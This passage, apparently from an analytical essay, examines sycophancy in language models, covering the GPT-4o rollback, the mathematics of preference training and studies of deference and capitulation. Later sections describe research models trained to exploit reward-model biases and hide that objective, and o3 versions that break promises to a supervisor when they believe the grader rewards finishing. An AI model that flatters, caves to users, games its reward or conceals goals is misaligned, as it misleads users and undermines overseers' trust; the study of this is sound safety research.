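Two days after the release, OpenAI saw that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. The next day it began to restore the previous version of GPT-4o, which took about 24 hours. It then promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to let behavioural problems block a launch even when users' ratings were good. In its first statement, quoted in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company admitted that it had "focused too much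 on short-term feedback".

Lambert interprets the episode as over-optimization, in which a model keeps improving on a stand-in for what people want after doing so no longer serves the real aim. He cites an experiment by Gao, Schulman and Hilton, who used one large reward model to represent people's true preferences and trained smaller ones to imitate it. As they optimized against a smaller model, the score it gave kept rising, while the large model's score rose and then fell. Lambert's main practical remedy is a stronger penalty for moving away from the starting model, which means a lower β. That would have softened the change in GPT-4o. But when the overall reward favours agreement, a lower β only slows the movement towards it, and OpenAI itself concluded that the mixture of signals was wrong.

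Some of the behaviour may not have come from rewards. OpenAI noted that users' stored memories sometimes made sycophancy worse, though it had no evidence of a general effect. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 models, including the original GPT-4o, and found that, with no further training, inserting a short user profile just before the user's message raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points on average.

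### No term for a motive

The reweighting formula contains probabilities, scores and a degree of pressure, but no term for a motive. Suppose two starting models both agree with the user about Sydney 30 per cent of the time. One learned to do so from polite text, and the other works out what the user would like to hear and says it. If their responses get the same scores, training raises both rates to 54 per cent. For the same reason, the ruler who judged his advisers only by what they said could not tell which ones agreed with him because they were agreeable and which did so out of ambition.

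Parris (2026), in *Semantic Reward Collapse and the Preservation of Epistemic Integrity*, argues that a single reward merges different complaints, so the reward does not indicate whether a rater disliked a response because it was false or because it interrupted the conversation. He treats sycophancy as a consequence of optimization and deliberately leaves out deception and agency. This is a reasonable way to limit an inquiry, but the mathematics does not require it, because a positive covariance between agreement and reward is equally compatible with a model that seeks approval and with one that does not.

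The formula also treats each prompt separately, so it leaves out how training on one prompt affects responses to others, which is where a motive would make a difference. A real network uses the same weights for all prompts, so rewarding agreement about capital cities may change what the model says about poems, business plans or its own mistakes. A model with a habit of agreeing and a model that aims to please could earn the same scores on every training prompt and still respond differently to prompts that nobody has scored.

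## What training leaves in the model: a habit or a wish for approval

The reweighting formula describes ideal training, in which a developer can set the probability of every response directly. A real developer can only adjust the network's weights, the billions of numbers that determine those probabilities, and each adjustment affects many responses at once. How these adjustments work limits which dispositions training can produce, and is relevant to whether we should say that a model is "rewarded" for agreeing.

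### How one update works

Many developers use a policy gradient method, where the "policy" is the model's probabilities of giving each response. The model writes several responses to a prompt, picking each word at random according to its current probabilities. The reward model scores the finished responses, and the training program subtracts the average score from each. The program then calculates how a tiny change in each weight would change each response's probability, and shifts the weights slightly to make above-average responses more likely and below-average ones less likely. It then repeats the process with another prompt.

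For a single response, the change in the weights is:

Δθ = step size × (score − average score) × ∇ log π(y | x)

Here θ stands for all the weights. The last term, the gradient, lists how sensitive the log-probability of response *y* is to each of them. (The penalty for moving away from the starting model is left out.)

A toy model can either agree with a user that Sydney is the capital of Australia or correct the user. It has one adjustable number for each response, and the difference between the two numbers is the log-odds of agreement. As before, it agrees 30 per cent of the time, agreement scores 1.0 and correction scores 0.5. The average score is 0.65, so agreement is 0.35 above average and correction 0.15 below. With a step size of 1, the expected update raises agreement's number by 0.3 × 0.35 and lowers correction's by 0.7 × 0.15, both 0.105. The log-odds rise by 0.21, and the model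 now agrees about 35 per cent of the time.

### One network or a population

A single network that changes seems very different from a council whose members come and go, but the mathematics is similar. *Evolution of Societies via Reinforcement Learning* (2024) draws on an equivalence between populations and policies. A council in which 30 of 100 advisers always agree corresponds to one adviser who agrees 30 per cent of the time. In evolutionary game theory, selection on such a population follows the replicator equation:

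rate of change of wᵢ = wᵢ × (rᵢ − r̄)

Type *i* has share wᵢ of the population and score rᵢ, and r̄ is the average score. *Neural Replicator Dynamics* (2019) shows that a policy gradient modified to correct for how probabilities depend on the parameters follows the same replicator dynamics. One discrete step of these dynamics is the reweighting formula with a pressure of 1, so two steps have the same effect as a pressure of 2.

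*Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (2026) calls the ordinary policy gradient a "warped" version of the replicator equation. Under the replicator equation, two types with the same score stay in the same ratio, which is why the ruler's dismissals never changed the ratio of his agreeable advisers to his ambitious ones. Under the ordinary gradient, the ratio can change because each type's adjustable number moves by its advantage multiplied by how common that type already is.

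Suppose a model agrees out of habit 20 per cent of the time, agrees by calculating what the user would like to hear 10 per cent of the time, and corrects the user the other 70 per cent. Agreement scores 1.0 either way, and correction scores 0.5. Training proceeds in small steps until the model corrects users only 10 per cent of the time. Habit would then account for 60 per cent of responses and calculation for 30 under the replicator equation, or about 75 and 15 under the ordinary gradient. Habit gains on calculation under the ordinary gradient only because it was more common at the start, and a model that began with more calculation than habit would move the other way.

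This example uses separate numbers for habit and calculation, whereas in a real network they would share many weights. It still gives a reason to think that the starting model can influence which disposition training leaves behind, even if the raters can't tell the two apart.

### Directed change and nearby solutions

A dog breeder needs to know only which dogs sit when asked, not what in their genes makes them do it. Training with a policy gradient uses more information than breeding, because the program calculates how each weight contributed to each response, whereas genetic mutations arise whether or not they would help.

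This contrast is easy to exaggerate. *Direct From Darwin* (2026) argues that people associate evolution with blind search because of a tradition in computing, not because of evolution's mathematics. Selection acting on a varied population also moves its average traits towards higher fitness. The paper cites work by Kucharavy and colleagues in which a class of evolutionary algorithms becomes equivalent, in the limit, to a standard form of gradient training.

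Selection in a population and training of a network are also both confined to nearby solutions, like Alchian's grasshopper on its mound of rocks. A population can try several solutions at once, while a network has only one set of weights at a time. Suppose a model would score best by identifying each rater's tastes and adapting to them, but a half-developed version of this skill guesses badly and scores worse than simple agreement. Small updates would then be unlikely to lead to the finished skill. So even if a model with a wish for approval would score well, we still need a reason to think that training could produce one.

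A language model has already learned to predict a vast amount of text in which people guess what others want to hear, so further training may only have to strengthen a skill that is partly there. This is consistent with The RLHF Book, which describes preference training as largely a matter of style and subtle preferences, with a smaller gain in capabilities.

### Does a model receive its reward?

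Ringer (2022), in *Models Don't "Get Reward"*, argues that the score in training goes to the program that alters the weights, and the model never sees it. If the model were conscious, Ringer suggests, it would wake without memories, act for a while, fall unconscious and wake again slightly changed. He compares training to asking 100 dogs to sit, breeding from those that do and killing the others. Over time this produces dogs that sit on command, even though none of them was ever given a biscuit. This differs from the usual way of teaching a dog to sit, in which the dog learns that sitting earns biscuits and sits to get more.

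Ringer applies the idea to an experiment by Langosco and colleagues with a video game called CoinRun. They trained a program on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end. When they moved the coin to the left, the program still ran to the right. Ringer finds this unsurprising, because reward had selected for running right as much as for seeking the coin. But incentives can produce the same kind of habit. A schoolboy who receives a sweet for each correct answer, in a test where every answer is "true", may learn to write "true" without reading the questions.

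Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, made a similar argument a few months earlier. He suggests replacing the word "reward" with "cognition-updater". Suppose a trainer presses a reward button whenever a robot puts rubbish in a bin. The robot is probably thinking about rubbish at the time, so training strengthens those thoughts. If the robot later finds out what the button does, it has no obvious reason to seize the button, since pressing it would only alter the robot's own future behaviour.

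Turner thinks that selection for reward does not change this conclusion. Evolution selected animals for passing on their genes, but it did not produce animals that aim to do so. Selecting for reward selects equally for whatever always accompanies reward. If the robot's goal is the only red object in its surroundings, training favours robots that seek red objects just as strongly as it favours robots that seek reward.

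These arguments are strong against the assumption that a trained model must want reward, but they do much less to rule out a wish for approval. This is because the reward is a number that the model may never encounter, while a user's pleasure often appears in the conversation itself, for instance in a message like "thanks, that's exactly what I hoped". Turner expects trained systems to pursue things that went along with reward in the past, and a pleased user is one of them.

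Ringer also allows for this possibility. He distinguishes two ways training on human approval could go wrong. The agreeable adviser illustrates the first, in which people may approve of behaviour they would reject if they knew more, and training then makes that behaviour more common. The ambitious adviser illustrates the second, in which training may produce a model with an internal goal closely correlated with the overseer's score, and the model might deceive people to achieve that goal.

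### Brains, levers and models that know about reward

One reply to Ringer is that a dog's brain does not receive biscuits either. The biscuit goes to the dog's stomach, while signals from its mouth and nose change its brain in ways that make sitting more likely. Borgstede (2024) treats learning within a single organism as a kind of selection, much as Ringer treats training. Yet dogs do want biscuits, so a system can want a reward even if the reward works by altering the system.

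Unlike the model, the dog can remember earlier biscuits and expect another, while the scores leave a trace only in the model's weights. This difference affects how a wish might arise but doesn't rule one out, since creatures can want things they have never had. Many training systems also include a network that learns to predict scores. This network sometimes shares weights with the model, so information about reward can reach the model more directly than in Ringer's picture.

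Another reply is that a system can learn to pursue reward even if the training method only selects. Suppose a network must pull one of two levers, and the left one always gives a reward. If the network has no record of past rewards, it learns to pull left and will keep doing so after the experimenters swap the levers. But if its input includes its recent rewards, and the levers swap from time to time during training, it can learn to try the other lever after a few failures. It will keep doing this after training ends, so it adjusts its behaviour to get the reward even though its weights are fixed. A chat model is in a similar position whenever the conversation contains the user's reactions to what it has said.

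*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) reports experimental evidence that reinforcement learning, or training by reward, can increase a model's tendency to seek reward.

Turner warned in 2022 that he had not analysed systems that start as language models, and he later conceded that this was a serious gap. He had reasoned that a system could not have thoughts about reward early in training, so training would strengthen other thoughts first. But a language model has already learned the concept of reward, along with stories about AI systems that seek it, before this training begins, so training could strengthen thoughts about reward from the start. He now considers reward-seeking more likely than he did, though he still doubts that ordinary training will spontaneously produce a system that prefers the reward signal to completing its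 task.

The concession matters even more for approval, since ordinary writing contains far more about people who want to be liked than about machines that want high scores. Researchers at Anthropic trained models on invented documents about reward hacking, which means earning reward in unintended ways. The models then did more or less of this, depending on the documents, and the change often survived further post-training. The documents were not about flattery, so the result shows only that ideas from text can affect what later training produces.

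### Three dispositions with the same training record

Some AI safety researchers ask which patterns inside a model would produce behaviour in training that leads to those patterns being kept in the released version. They describe three candidates. A pattern might aim at being selected, or at something close to that, such as a high score. It might aim at selection only as a means to some other goal, which a released model will have more power to achieve. Or the model might have a collection of local habits, such as agreeing with confident users and praising first drafts, each of which happened to do well on certain prompts.

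At court, the three patterns would correspond to a man who loves the ruler's favour for its own sake, a man who wants favour so that he can become chancellor, and the agreeable adviser. The first two would be motivated flatterers. The table shows how the three patterns should differ if circumstances change and, where it matters, the model knows about the change.

| Internal pattern | If raters begin to prefer criticism | If scores no longer affect which model is released |
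|---|---|---|
| Aims at a high score | Criticises | Still tries to score well |
| Aims at later power | Criticises | Has no reason to try |
| Collection of local habits | Keeps agreeing until retrained | Keeps agreeing |

All three patterns can produce the same behaviour during training, but this is strictly true only if there is one best way to behave and each pattern has become good enough to produce it. Training usually stops well before that point. A collection of habits will probably fail on unusual prompts, while a model that calculates what raters want will sometimes misjudge them. Training should therefore favour habits when the raters are similar and the prompts are familiar, and favour calculating what raters want when the raters vary widely.

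The approach also has a limit that its proponents acknowledge. It explains motives by what training selected, but people get many of their motives from culture and from thinking about what they want. AI systems that can remember, deliberate and communicate with each other for long periods might also acquire motives that their training did not select.

### Butlin's test for having a goal

In *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, Butlin (2022) proposes a way to tell from a system's training whether it has a goal or only a function, as a heart does. On his account, a system has a goal only if it learned to produce outputs because of what they lead to. The learning process must respond to how outputs change later inputs and work to increase reward over a whole episode of interaction.

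Butlin contrasts two programs. AlexNet labels pictures with one of 1,000 categories. During training it received the correct label after each picture, and its answer did not affect which picture came next. It therefore has the function of classifying pictures but no goal. The other program, which he calls DQN, learned to play Atari video games from the screen and the score. A move in a game may earn nothing at once but lead to a position where points are available, so DQN had to learn the value of reaching such positions. After each move, it adjusted its estimate of the move's value in the direction of this error:

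R + γ × Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

Here Q(s, a) is the program's estimate of the total reward that will follow action *a* in situation *s*. R is the immediate reward, Q(s′, a′) is the estimate for the best action in the next situation, and γ reduces the weight of later rewards. If a move leads to a better situation than expected, its estimated value rises. Over many games, this also raises the estimates for the earlier moves that made a reward possible.

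By the same calculation, training an assistant on whole conversations can favour flattery where training on single replies would not. Suppose a user presents a poor business plan and will ask for help with it afterwards. A compliment scores 0.4 and criticism scores 0.5. But the compliment puts him in a good mood, so the next reply scores 0.9, compared with 0.5 after criticism. Training on the first reply alone favours criticism. If γ is 1, training on the whole conversation favours the compliment, by 1.3 to 1.0, because of its effect on the user's next message. By Butlin's test, only training on the whole conversation gives the model a goal.

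Even when training uses conversations with several turns, γ is effectively zero if each reply is judged separately and gets no credit for later approval, so the compliment still scores lower.

Butlin's treatment of slot machines supports this verdict on single replies. In a bandit problem, a program must find out which of several slot machines pays best, and its choices don't change the machines. Butlin says that systems for solving such problems are not generally agents, which on his account means they don't have goals. Training on single replies is similar, because the next prompt doesn't depend on the last reply.

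Butlin's account is less clear if we look at a reply word by word. Each word becomes part of the input for the next, and the score for the complete reply affects the probability of every word in it. Butlin accepts that a system can have a goal if it merely records the total reward that follows each action, without representing where the action leads. By that standard, a model trained on single replies could learn to open with "Great question" because of what those words make possible later in the reply.

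Butlin denies that base models are agents, because their outputs in training do not affect their inputs. He adds that a model cannot choose a word for the sake of later ones unless its outputs affected its inputs in training and it has some way to evaluate whole sequences. Preference training meets the first requirement and, through the reward model, arguably the second. Butlin mentions InstructGPT, an early assistant trained on human ratings, but doesn't say whether it has goals. However, he argues that a translation program that compares whole sentences before choosing one is not an agent, because he treats the whole sentence as its output. If we likewise treat a whole reply as the output, training on single replies does not meet the first requirement.

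For flattery, it makes more sense to treat the whole reply as the unit of analysis, rather than each word. A flatterer is trying to affect another person, and the model's own previous words are not another person's reaction. Even if word-by-word training did create a goal, it would be to complete a reply that scores well, which is quite different from wanting to be liked.

Passing the test would not establish a wish for approval either. A model trained on whole conversations might open with a compliment out of habit, because compliments had been rewarded before. Butlin says that his account does not describe what it is for a person to have a goal in mind, or for an animal to act towards a goal instead of from habit. An adviser who has gradually come to open every audience with a compliment, because those audiences went better, could pass the test without ever having wondered why.

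Butlin (2023), in *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency*, describes a more demanding kind of agency, arguing that systems that use a model of their environment to search ahead can reasonably be said to act for reasons. In an earlier paper, he imagines a chatbot that does this by predicting how a user would respond to each possible reply and evaluating the resulting state of the conversation. If the chatbot valued those states for how pleased the user was, and chose its compliments accordingly, the compliments would be motivated flattery.

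Butlin's test depends on a model's history, so a model that passes it still has its goal after developers stop changing its weights. But a second model that learned the same behaviour by imitating the first would have no goal, because its own training never responded to the consequences of its outputs. Butlin also accepts that a chance copy of a person would not immediately be an agent. This is as hard to believe as the claim that an accidental copy of an assistant would lack the original's motives.

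Imitation is a much more practical problem than chance copies. A base model learns to predict writing by many people, some of whom were flattering someone for gain. By Butlin's test, agreement learned this way serves no goal of the model's own. But to predict ambitious people well, a network may have to represent what they want and how they try to get it. We cannot use his test to determine whether those representations also drive what the model says to users.

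## Was the agreement selected by approval at all?

Raters don't score a base model's output, so if the model already agrees with people's claims, approval cannot have selected that agreement. The model may have learned it from human writing. When someone says that the answer is B, the next speaker often says B too, perhaps because the first speaker was right or because people like to get along. A model that predicts such text well will give B a higher probability after someone claims that B is the answer. On this view, approval training didn't create the habit of agreeing but strengthens, weakens or redirects it.

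A ruler can end up with a flattering council in the same way. Suppose he recruits from a town where children learn never to contradict their elders. His advisers will praise his plans in their first week, before he has dismissed anyone. If he later dismisses the few critics, that explains only the increase in flattery that follows.

### Early tests of base models

According to Yao and colleagues, Ethan Perez and colleagues reported in 2022 that large base models already tended to agree with opinions a user had stated, and that training on human feedback neither increased nor removed this tendency. Sharma and colleagues later ran other tests on a 52-billion-parameter assistant from that work. During reinforcement learning, the assistant became more sycophantic in its comments on users' work and in its answers to questions, but showed no clear trend in how often it repeated users' mistakes.

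Wei, Huang and colleagues (2023) studied Google's PaLM models in *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models*. According to Yao and colleagues, base models with at least 62 billion parameters were sycophantic, and the models became more so after training on examples of instructions and responses. The instruction-trained models accepted a user's wrong sum but rejected the same sum when nobody had endorsed it. Training on further, generated examples could reduce the sycophancy. Although these examples contained no mathematics, all but the smallest model then got nearly every sum right whatever the user thought. Examples can therefore change how much a model agrees without anyone scoring its responses.

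In *OpenAI base models are not sycophantic at any size* (2023), the blogger nostalgebraist ran one of Perez's tests on OpenAI's base models and found little or no sycophancy. The base model davinci agreed with the user 53.7 per cent of the time, where guessing between the two options would give 50 per cent. A different lead-in to the model's answer, suggested by a reader, raised the figure only to 56.7 per cent. Base models from different companies therefore seemed to differ, for reasons nobody could explain. Some of OpenAI's later instruction-tuned models clearly did agree with users.

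### Separating influence from firmness

Yao and colleagues tried to settle the matter in October 2026 by testing models at each available stage of training. They used 13 saved versions of open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, from five lineages, each made up of a base model and the versions trained from it. For OLMo-2 and Tülu-3, they had versions saved after training on examples, after preference training and at release. For Llama 3.1, Qwen2.5 and Mistral, they had only the base model and the released assistant. Tülu-3 starts from the Llama 3.1 base model.

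The questions came from four multiple-choice datasets. Each model saw every question with and without a sentence such as "I think the answer is B". Earlier researchers had mostly counted how often the answer changed. Yao and colleagues also read the probability that the model gave to each letter, and calculated two quantities:

lead = ln(probability of the model's own answer) − ln(probability of the suggested answer)

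push = lead without the suggestion − lead with the suggestion

The lead without the suggestion measures how firmly the model held its answer, and the push measures how far the suggestion moved the lead. Suppose a base model gives the correct answer, C, a probability of 60 per cent and B 20 per cent. Its lead is ln(60/20), or 1.1. After the user suggests B, the probabilities are 30 per cent for C and 50 per cent for B, and the lead is −0.5. The push of 1.6 was enough to change the answer. Now suppose an assistant trained from that model starts with 95 per cent on C and 1 per cent on B, a lead of 4.6. The same push leaves C 19 times as likely as B, so the assistant keeps its answer even though the suggestion influenced it just as much.

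Real models differ in much this way. Post-training increased the typical lead by a factor of 2 to 20. The released assistants typically gave their chosen answer a probability of at least 89 per cent, yet they were right only 57 to 71 per cent of the time on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Because they were firmer, they changed their answers less often than their base models when the suggestion came with the question. *Decomposing Factual Sycophancy in Language Models* (De Marez, De Bruyne and Daelemans, 2026) compared base and instruction-tuned models from six families. Yao and colleagues summarise its result as similar, with instruction tuning mainly making models firmer, not harder to move.

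### Deference in base models

A suggestion moved every base model towards the suggested answer, and some suggestions moved it further than others. Yao and colleagues picked ten comparisons, such as whether a professor's claim has more influence than a claim from a stranger who is nearly always wrong. Across all lineages and datasets, the comparisons came out the same way in the base model and the released assistant in 196 of 200 cases.

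This is strong evidence that the order of influence predates approval, but weaker evidence that base models judge credibility. Some of the ten comparisons concern only wording, such as "I insist the answer is B" against "I think the answer might be B". The sentence "One of the listed options is B" also had between half and all of the effect of the professor's claim, although it endorses nothing, so only the effect beyond this bare mention should count as deference. In the base models, that extra effect was about 1 in log-odds for a professor or the user, which multiplies the odds of the suggested answer by about 2.7. An unreliable stranger's claim had about the same effect as a bare mention, so the base models gave some credit to a professor but did not discount a bad source.

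Post-training added a small discount for unreliable sources. In OLMo-2, Qwen2.5 and Mistral, it also raised the influence of a professor or the user to 2 to 4 log-odds above that of a bare mention, which multiplies the odds by 7 to 55. The models descended from Llama 3.1 stayed roughly level with their base model. Approval may therefore explain why deference grew in some lineages, but not why it existed before post-training.

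Larger models give another reason to doubt that deference is mainly a way of pleasing the user. In the Qwen2.5 base models, the user's opinion had slightly more influence than the professor's at 7 billion parameters and slightly less at the largest size. Among the released assistants, the professor's advantage at the largest size was greater, at 1.8. If training had taught these assistants to defer to please the user, we would expect the user's opinion to have more influence. The comparison isn't decisive, because a user who quotes a professor probably hopes that the professor is right.

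### Capitulation appears after training on examples

To test for capitulation, Yao and colleagues let the model answer and then replied, "Are you sure? I don't think that's right," without giving a reason or suggesting another answer. They could test only three base models, because the OLMo-2 base model stopped answering with a letter after this reply. For each model, they divided the questions it had answered correctly into five equal groups by firmness.

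At each level of firmness, every post-trained version gave up a larger share of its correct answers than its base model did. The three base models gave up almost none of their firmest answers and at most 20 per cent in every other group, except for Qwen2.5's two least firm groups. The released assistants gave up more than half of their loosely held answers, and Llama 3.1's assistant gave up nearly all of them. They also gave up between 6 and 52 per cent of their firmest answers.

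The models already capitulated after training on examples, before anyone had compared their responses. In the Tülu-3 lineage, capitulation was highest at that stage, and preference training then reduced it. In OLMo-2, the rate rose at each stage after training on examples. Preference training can therefore increase capitulation, but a model can learn to capitulate by imitation alone.

The results changed when the user's reply named an alternative. The post-trained models switched to B on 12 to 52 per cent of the questions they knew when "I think the answer is B" came with the question, and on 61 to 100 per cent when it came after they had answered. Holding an answer firmly usually did little to prevent a switch, and OLMo-2 abandoned all its firmest answers at every stage of post-training. Yao and colleagues call this compliance, because a model that treated the user's opinion as evidence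 should change its firm answers less often than its other answers. Qwen2.5's assistant did behave that way, changing about a quarter of its firmest answers, fewer than its base model did.

The Llama 3.1 base model also changed about half of its answers when the user named an alternative, regardless of its confidence in them. The finding that base models rarely give in therefore holds only when the user objects without naming an alternative.

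### Why the studies disagree

Huang and Cai (2026), in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, studied a much larger collection, 741 saved versions from 30 lineages, and reached a different conclusion. They gave each model a short moral story, such as one whose narrator puts peanuts in cookies for a friend with a deadly allergy. They wrote the model's verdict themselves, either "wrong" or "acceptable", and then had the user disagree. As a control, they also had the user make a neutral remark, because models often drop a verdict without any pressure. One early version of OLMo-3 did so 46 per cent of the time.

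In most lineages, both deference and capitulation appeared before post-training. The typical change between base model and release was only 11 percentage points, in either direction. Apertus, a Swiss model, was an exception. A contrary opinion increased its rate of abandoning a verdict by 10 points in the base model and by 27 points after training on examples.

Part of the conflict with Yao and colleagues probably comes from the number of possible answers. If a verdict can only be "wrong" or "acceptable", a user who rejects one implies the other. A model that seems to give in to a bare objection may then be deferring to the claim it implies. Yao and colleagues' results support this, since the exception to their finding about base models came from questions with two options.

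Modern base models are often trained on more than ordinary human writing. When OLMo-3's developers added data containing instructions late in pretraining, the effect of a contrary opinion jumped from 24 to 59 points within 2,000 training steps. Qwen2.5's developers used earlier Qwen assistants to filter its pretraining text and write some of it, as Gupta, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note in *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases*. If raters had shaped those assistants, their approval could have influenced the new base model without anyone rating it.

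Gupta and colleagues compared base models and assistants from five families using seven kinds of misleading cue, including a suggested answer. The Llama 3.1 base model switched to the wrong answer on 11 questions, and its assistant on about 5,950. Three other families showed the same pattern, but the Qwen2.5 base model switched more often than its assistant. The distinction Yao and colleagues draw between push and firmness does not reconcile this result with theirs, although they present it as doing so. Firmer assistants should change their answers less often than base models, but in four of the five families they changed them far more often.

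The way changed answers were counted may explain some of the difference. Gupta and colleagues reported numbers of changed answers, not rates, and counted a question only if the model had answered it correctly without the cue. A base model that got fewer questions right in their format would have had fewer answers that could count as changed. They also found a trace of deference in the base models' activations. A simple classifier could use them to partly predict which suggested answers the matching assistant would accept. It scored 0.70 on average when the prompt included the suggestion and 0.54 when it did not, where 0.5 is chance.

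Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues (2026) found in *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* that after a mild objection, a model with 4 billion parameters gave up 40.7 per cent of its correct answers and one with 3 billion gave up 51.7 per cent. Yao and colleagues cite these as results for base models. But Genadi and colleagues use "base" in their table for a model whose activations they had not altered, so they may have tested assistants.

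Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, looked for sycophancy in OLMo-3's activations instead of in its answers. They had the model write about a sycophantic character and about one with the opposite trait. The difference between its average activations in the two cases gave them a direction they could add to the activations to make the model more sycophantic. A direction extracted after only 0.22 per cent of pretraining still made the finished assistant more sycophantic.

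This shows that a model can represent flattery long before anyone rewards it, which makes it more plausible that later training could draw on that representation. It does not show that the base model tends to flatter, because a model can represent a behaviour without being inclined towards it.

### What approval can still explain

Selection by approval is a more plausible explanation for capitulation than for deference. Base models already defer, and post-training mostly changes how much. Capitulation to a bare objection was rare in the base models that Yao and colleagues could test, and common after post-training. But capitulation appeared after training on examples, which weakens the case for approval, and so does an experiment on preference training itself.

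*Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) reports how OLMo-3 responded when challenged on 1,000 questions that it had answered correctly. The model gave up 12 per cent of its answers after training on examples and 32 per cent after preference training. Selection by approval may not explain this increase, because nobody had judged the responses in nearly half of the preference pairs. In those pairs, the developers treated the response from a large model, Qwen3-32B, as better than the one from a small model, Qwen3-0.6B.

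The pairs contained no obvious examples of capitulation either. Users corrected a fact in only 11 conversations, or 0.004 per cent of the data, and both responses then did what the user asked. But the large model capitulated 22.5 times as often as the small one when challenged. When Blank and colleagues trained OLMo-3 only on pairs from these two models, it capitulated 35 per cent of the time. When they swapped the labels, so that the small model's responses counted as better, the rate fell to 0.6 per cent. OLMo-3 had apparently learned this difference between the two models from responses on unrelated subjects.

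In Sober's terms, there was selection of capitulation but no selection for it. The developers wanted the better model's responses, and capitulation came with them. That large model may have learned to capitulate from human raters, in which case approval selected for capitulation when that model was trained. Otherwise, preference training increased capitulation even though no one had approved of it.

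Preference training does not always have this effect. Blank and colleagues found, as Yao and colleagues had, that it slightly reduced capitulation in Tülu-3. It may have more effect on which answers a model gives up than on how often it gives them up. Huang and Cai gave the story about the peanuts to two assistants trained from the same Llama 3.1 base model. The user's disagreement raised the chance of a changed verdict from 12 to 94 per cent in one assistant, but only from 49 to 60 per cent in the other. For Tülu-3, they could predict most of this pattern across stories from the version saved after preference training, but very little from the base model.

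Most of these experiments used small open models and questions with a few fixed answers. Yao and colleagues read a single letter from each model after at most two messages from the user. A larger assistant that reasons before it answers, or that a user presses for an hour, may behave differently. Yao and colleagues also tested base models and assistants with up to 72 billion parameters on one dataset, and suggestions still had about as much influence. However, they did not repeat the test of capitulation at that size.

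They also did not measure overpraise, which was prominent in the GPT-4o update. A multiple-choice test cannot show whether a model will call a bad business plan brilliant. Sharma and colleagues came closer when they observed comments on users' work becoming more sycophantic during reinforcement learning. This suggests that selection by approval may explain praise better than it explains deference or capitulation.

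## Does selected agreement behave like a pursuit of approval?

The origin of a model's agreement does not settle what drives it now. A man who learned as a boy to agree with his elders may later discover that agreeing benefits him, and continue for that reason. Motives and habits lead to different behaviour when circumstances change. Someone who wants approval looks for new ways to win it and stops trying when it is out of reach, but someone who agrees out of habit does not reliably do either.

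Suppose the ruler grows tired of compliments but mentions that he admires good chess players. The ambitious adviser, who has never gained anything by playing chess, starts taking lessons. The agreeable adviser keeps complimenting him. Now suppose the ruler asks both men to give their opinion of the war in a sealed letter, which a historian will open when everyone concerned is dead. The ambitious adviser can be frank without risking the ruler's favour, while the agreeable one probably writes that the plan is brilliant.

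The same two predictions apply to a model that pursues approval. If it is told that whoever judges its replies likes a feature that training never rewarded, it should start to include that feature. If it is told that the user will never see its reply, it should stop agreeing with the user more than the evidence supports. Both predictions assume that the model believes what it is told. The new behaviour must also appear without further training, because selection during that training could otherwise explain it, just as the traffic in Alchian's example moved to another road although no traveller had changed course.

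### A model built to please reward models

To test whether teams of investigators could uncover a model's hidden objective, Marks and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) built one that exploits the faults of reward models and conceals that it does so. *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) repeated the work on the open model Llama 3.3 70B with a simpler training method.

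Both groups started by training a model on invented documents that described 52 biases of reward models. According to these documents, reward models prefer recipes that contain chocolate, for instance, and answers about sport that ask the user to name his favourite teams. In the replication, the researchers then trained the model on pairs of its own responses, favouring those that exploited more of the biases. They did this for 46 biases and held out five, removing every example they could find in which a held-out bias was used or could have been. (The remaining one is apparently a bias against admitting that training has flaws, which they used later to teach the model concealment.)

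The held-out biases correspond to the chess lessons. The model had been trained on documents stating that reward models give higher scores to responses with these features, but it had not been rewarded for including them. After training on the pairs, it included them more often than after training on the documents alone. Marks and colleagues' model had also generalized in this way.

The result depended on the training method. When Sheshadri and colleagues trained the model to imitate the high-scoring responses, it exploited the trained biases more but the held-out ones less. They suspect that their filter missed some examples that could have used a held-out bias but didn't. Imitating such examples would teach the model to leave the feature out.

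Another explanation of the success is that the model learned to do whatever the documents described, regardless of what reward models prefer. To test this, the researchers gave the model several news articles, one of which revealed a new preference, such as a liking for bullet points. Sometimes the preference belonged to a reward model and sometimes to somebody else, such as a mathematician or an academic reviewer. A model that aims to please reward models should adopt the preference more readily in the first case. During training, this difference grew by 11 percentage points in the version built on Anthropic's Haiku model. In the Llama version it grew only slightly, and the margins of error largely overlapped. The Llama model therefore found new ways to please reward models among the biases it had read about in training, but there is little evidence that it would do the same with reward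 models' preferences in general.

The researchers also found a pattern of internal activity that appeared both when the Llama model exploited quite different biases and when it read the invented documents. This suggests that the behaviours have a common cause. However, a habit of doing what the documents described would produce the same pattern. The pattern also appeared in response to chemical terms.

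These models show that training can produce something close to a wish for a high score, but not that ordinary training does so, because the researchers wrote the documents about what reward models like and generated many of the training responses under an instruction to maximize the reward model's score. The resulting model also differs from an ordinary flatterer in that some of what it does, such as putting chocolate in a hummus recipe, is unlikely to please the user.

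### Changing what a model believes about its grader

Højmark and colleagues studied a setting closer to ordinary training. They used versions of OpenAI's o3, a model that reasons before it answers, saved during reinforcement learning meant to improve its abilities. These versions had received no safety training. The researchers changed only what the models believed about the grader, the automated process that scores their work, and checked whether their behaviour changed accordingly. They did not try to give the models a new motive.

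To do this, they trained two copies of each version on opposite sets of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewards finishing the task at all costs, while OpenAI's leaders want honesty. In the other set, the preferences are reversed. Each copy then faced a coding task in which it had to promise a supervisor not to use an editing tool that it needed to finish.

A version from late in training broke its promise 87 per cent of the time when it believed that the grader rewarded finishing, and 9 per cent when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty. An early version did so 40 and 24 per cent of the time, respectively. The late version also changed its behaviour more than the early one in a second task, which tempted it to falsify reports to a regulator.

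The late version behaves much like an adviser who follows whichever taste he thinks prevails. If a model believes only that the grader likes a certain style of code, it may adopt that style because it infers that users like it too. The opposing documents rule out this innocent explanation by setting the grader against the company's leaders, though a difference in how they portray the two could still have affected the result.

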